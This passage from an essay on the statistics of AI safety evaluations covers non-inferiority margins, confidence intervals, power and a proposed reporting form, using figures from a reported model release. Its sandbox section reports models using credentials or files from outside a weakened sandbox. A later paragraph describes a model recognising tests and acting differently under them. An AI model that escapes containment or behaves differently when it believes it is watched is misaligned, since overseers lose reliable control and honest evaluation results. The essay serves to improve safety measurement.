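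The margin needs a justification. Safeguard A refuses 4 percent of harmless prompts, so an increase of 2 points would mean 50 percent more needless refusals, or 20,000 more per million harmless requests. Margins can also accumulate. In a series of five safeguards, if each can be up to 2 points worse than the one before, the last could be 8 points worse than the first. A developer can avoid this by comparing every new version with the same reference.

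Non-inferiority claims appear in announcements of new models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that the company considers the safeguards as robust as before. The statement about robustness is a non-inferiority claim about dangerous requests. Supporting it would require a margin and an upper limit on how many more of these requests get through.

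### Claude Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox

Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a model from the rest of a computer system. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

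The conclusions these percentages can support depend on the number of scenarios, which can't be determined from the percentages alone. However, some numbers can be ruled out. With 100 scenarios, for example, each rate would be a whole percentage. If each model faced the same number of scenarios once, the smallest number that gives both 3.1 and 3.3 percent after rounding is 359. With 359 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 would have left the sandbox in 11 and Opus 5.5 in 12. This minimum doesn't apply if the models faced different numbers of scenarios or made several attempts at each.

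The table shows approximate 95 percent intervals for the difference from Mythos 5.2, calculated with the ordinary unpaired formula for three possible numbers of independent scenarios.

| Scenarios per model | Mythos 5 minus Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 minus Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | 30.6 to 41.2 points | −2.4 to +2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 32.7 to 39.1 points | −1.3 to +1.7 points |
| 10,000 | 34.9 to 36.9 points | −0.3 to +0.7 points |

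The improvement over Mythos 5 is too large to be sampling error in any test of reasonable size. Even with 30 scenarios per model, one failure against 12 would give p ≈ 0.001. An unpaired test would need about 59,000 scenarios per model for the difference from Opus 5.5 to be significant. If both models faced the same scenarios, 3,000 could be enough, but only if Opus 5.5 failed on every scenario that Mythos 5.2 failed on. The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, is therefore justified in claiming fewer escapes than Mythos 5 but not, on these percentages, fewer than Opus 5.5.

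Two similar percentages also wouldn't be enough to show that Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are equally safe in this respect. The unpaired equivalence test would need about 2,600 scenarios per model to show that their rates differ by less than 1 point. Without the number of scenarios, a reader can't calculate an upper limit for either model's rate or tell whether the data support a claim of equal safety.

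In a test of finding software flaws from the same release, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3 percent. Because the release includes the number of vulnerabilities, a reader can calculate that the 8.3-point difference has a 95 percent interval from about 6 to 11 points if the vulnerabilities are independent. A paired analysis would probably narrow that interval.

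All these intervals account only for random variation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing set-up alone can change coding scores by more than the few points that often separate leading models. If that also happens in sandbox tests, a difference of 0.2 points could easily come from the set-up.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), written by an outside reader of the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), examines a separate set of automated audits. A judge found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and acted on that belief in 43 percent of these transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness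 changes the model's behaviour. If awareness also made Mythos 5.2 more cautious in the sandbox, the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent would overstate the improvement in real use, and testing more scenarios of the same kind would not correct this.

### What to ask of a safety report

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety tests. It explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Taken literally, a score of 3.1 percent against 3.3 would meet that definition. Anthropic adds that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking of every result what the test measured and which claims that supports.

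Kaur turns such questions into a 22-field form that a developer would complete for each model and category of harm before citing a clean result as evidence of safety. According to Kaur, laboratories already have all the data the form requires. This is true of the most basic fields but too optimistic for the form as a whole.

| Information in the form | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Unit of analysis, exact numbers of trials and failures, answers per prompt | Copying numbers the team already has |
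| Minimum detectable effect | A decision before the test |
| Correlation among related results | Several prompts per family or several answers per prompt |
| How often the attack exposes harm in a known unsafe model and in an acceptably safe one | Reference models and extra test runs |
| Results on reworded prompts and unfamiliar attacks | Further testing |

The form also asks how much evidence the developer requires, and Kaur derives this from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $L$ be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let $O_0$ be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Deployment is then the better choice only if the result multiplies those odds by no more than

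$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0} .$$

A regulator who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds that the system is unsafe, needs a result that reduces those odds a hundredfold. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1 percent from 0.5 percent takes 915 prompts without a failure, and distinguishing 0.1 percent from 0.05 percent takes 9,204. Stating the ratio $L$ and the starting odds $O_0$ lets critics argue about these assumptions instead of the conclusion.

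Kaur designed the form for a single system that produced no harmful responses, so it needs changes before teams can use it to compare two methods. It has no field for discordant prompts, meaning those that only one method failed. A comparison should report how many prompts both methods failed, how many only the first failed and how many only the second failed. These three counts and the total are enough to reproduce McNemar's test and the paired interval. The form's "observed power" field could also cause confusion, because Kaur means power against an effect chosen beforehand, but the term usually refers to the uninformative calculation of power from the observed difference.

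Detecting a small difference can take thousands of prompts or many training runs, so a rule that every comparison must have 80 percent power would exclude laboratories that can't afford them. Those laboratories could still follow a rule that every comparison must disclose its counts and its minimum detectable effect, and publishing counts costs almost nothing. A small laboratory with 100 prompts could publish a wide interval, and if several laboratories ran similar tests, someone could combine their counts into a more precise estimate.

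Another objection is that teams would fill in the fields as a formality. A developer could calculate a minimum detectable effect after the test and put it in an appendix without softening any claim, or choose a non-inferiority margin just above the upper limit. Kaur therefore recommends that developers register the harm categories, target rates, sampling plan and decision criteria before deciding on deployment. Kaur also wants independent evaluators to assess whether a test's power and coverage are enough to support the claim.

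Even exact counts are of limited use without a decision rule. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a result from the Mythos 5.2 system card: 13 of 16 participants in a biology exercise said they could not have finished the task in time without the model. A reader can calculate a 95 percent Wilson interval of 57 to 93 percent from these counts. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the biology results as a whole did not cross its next risk threshold, but objects that nobody can tell what higher number would have crossed it.

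Standard forms may also be premature in some areas. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the measurement science of AI safety as still relatively immature in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. This is a reason not to make all 22 fields compulsory yet, but it isn't a reason to make reporting numerators and denominators optional.

### A reporting statement for safeguards A and B

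Suppose the company ran the human check described earlier, which put both safeguards' failure rates at 8 percent, and also the test with 1,000 harmless prompts. Its report could read:

> Testers sent the same 300 independently written harmful prompts through two safeguards, A and B, and collected one answer per prompt from each. An automated judge counted 30 failures for A and 21 for B. Both failed on 15 prompts, only A on 15, and only B on 6. The paired difference was 3.0 points in B's favour (95 percent interval 0.0 to 6.0; McNemar's mid-p test, p = 0.052). People then labelled all 51 flagged responses and a random 183 of the other 549. After correction with these labels, the failure rate was 8 percent for each safeguard, with an interval for the difference of about −4 to +4 points. The testers calculated after the test that a comparison this precise has 80 percent power only for differences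 of about 6 points or more. The results do not show that B prevents more harm, or that the safeguards are equivalent. On 1,000 harmless prompts, B refused 0.6 points more often than A, and the interval's upper limit of 1.4 points was below the 2-point margin set before the test. These intervals do not account for kinds of prompt missing from the tests.
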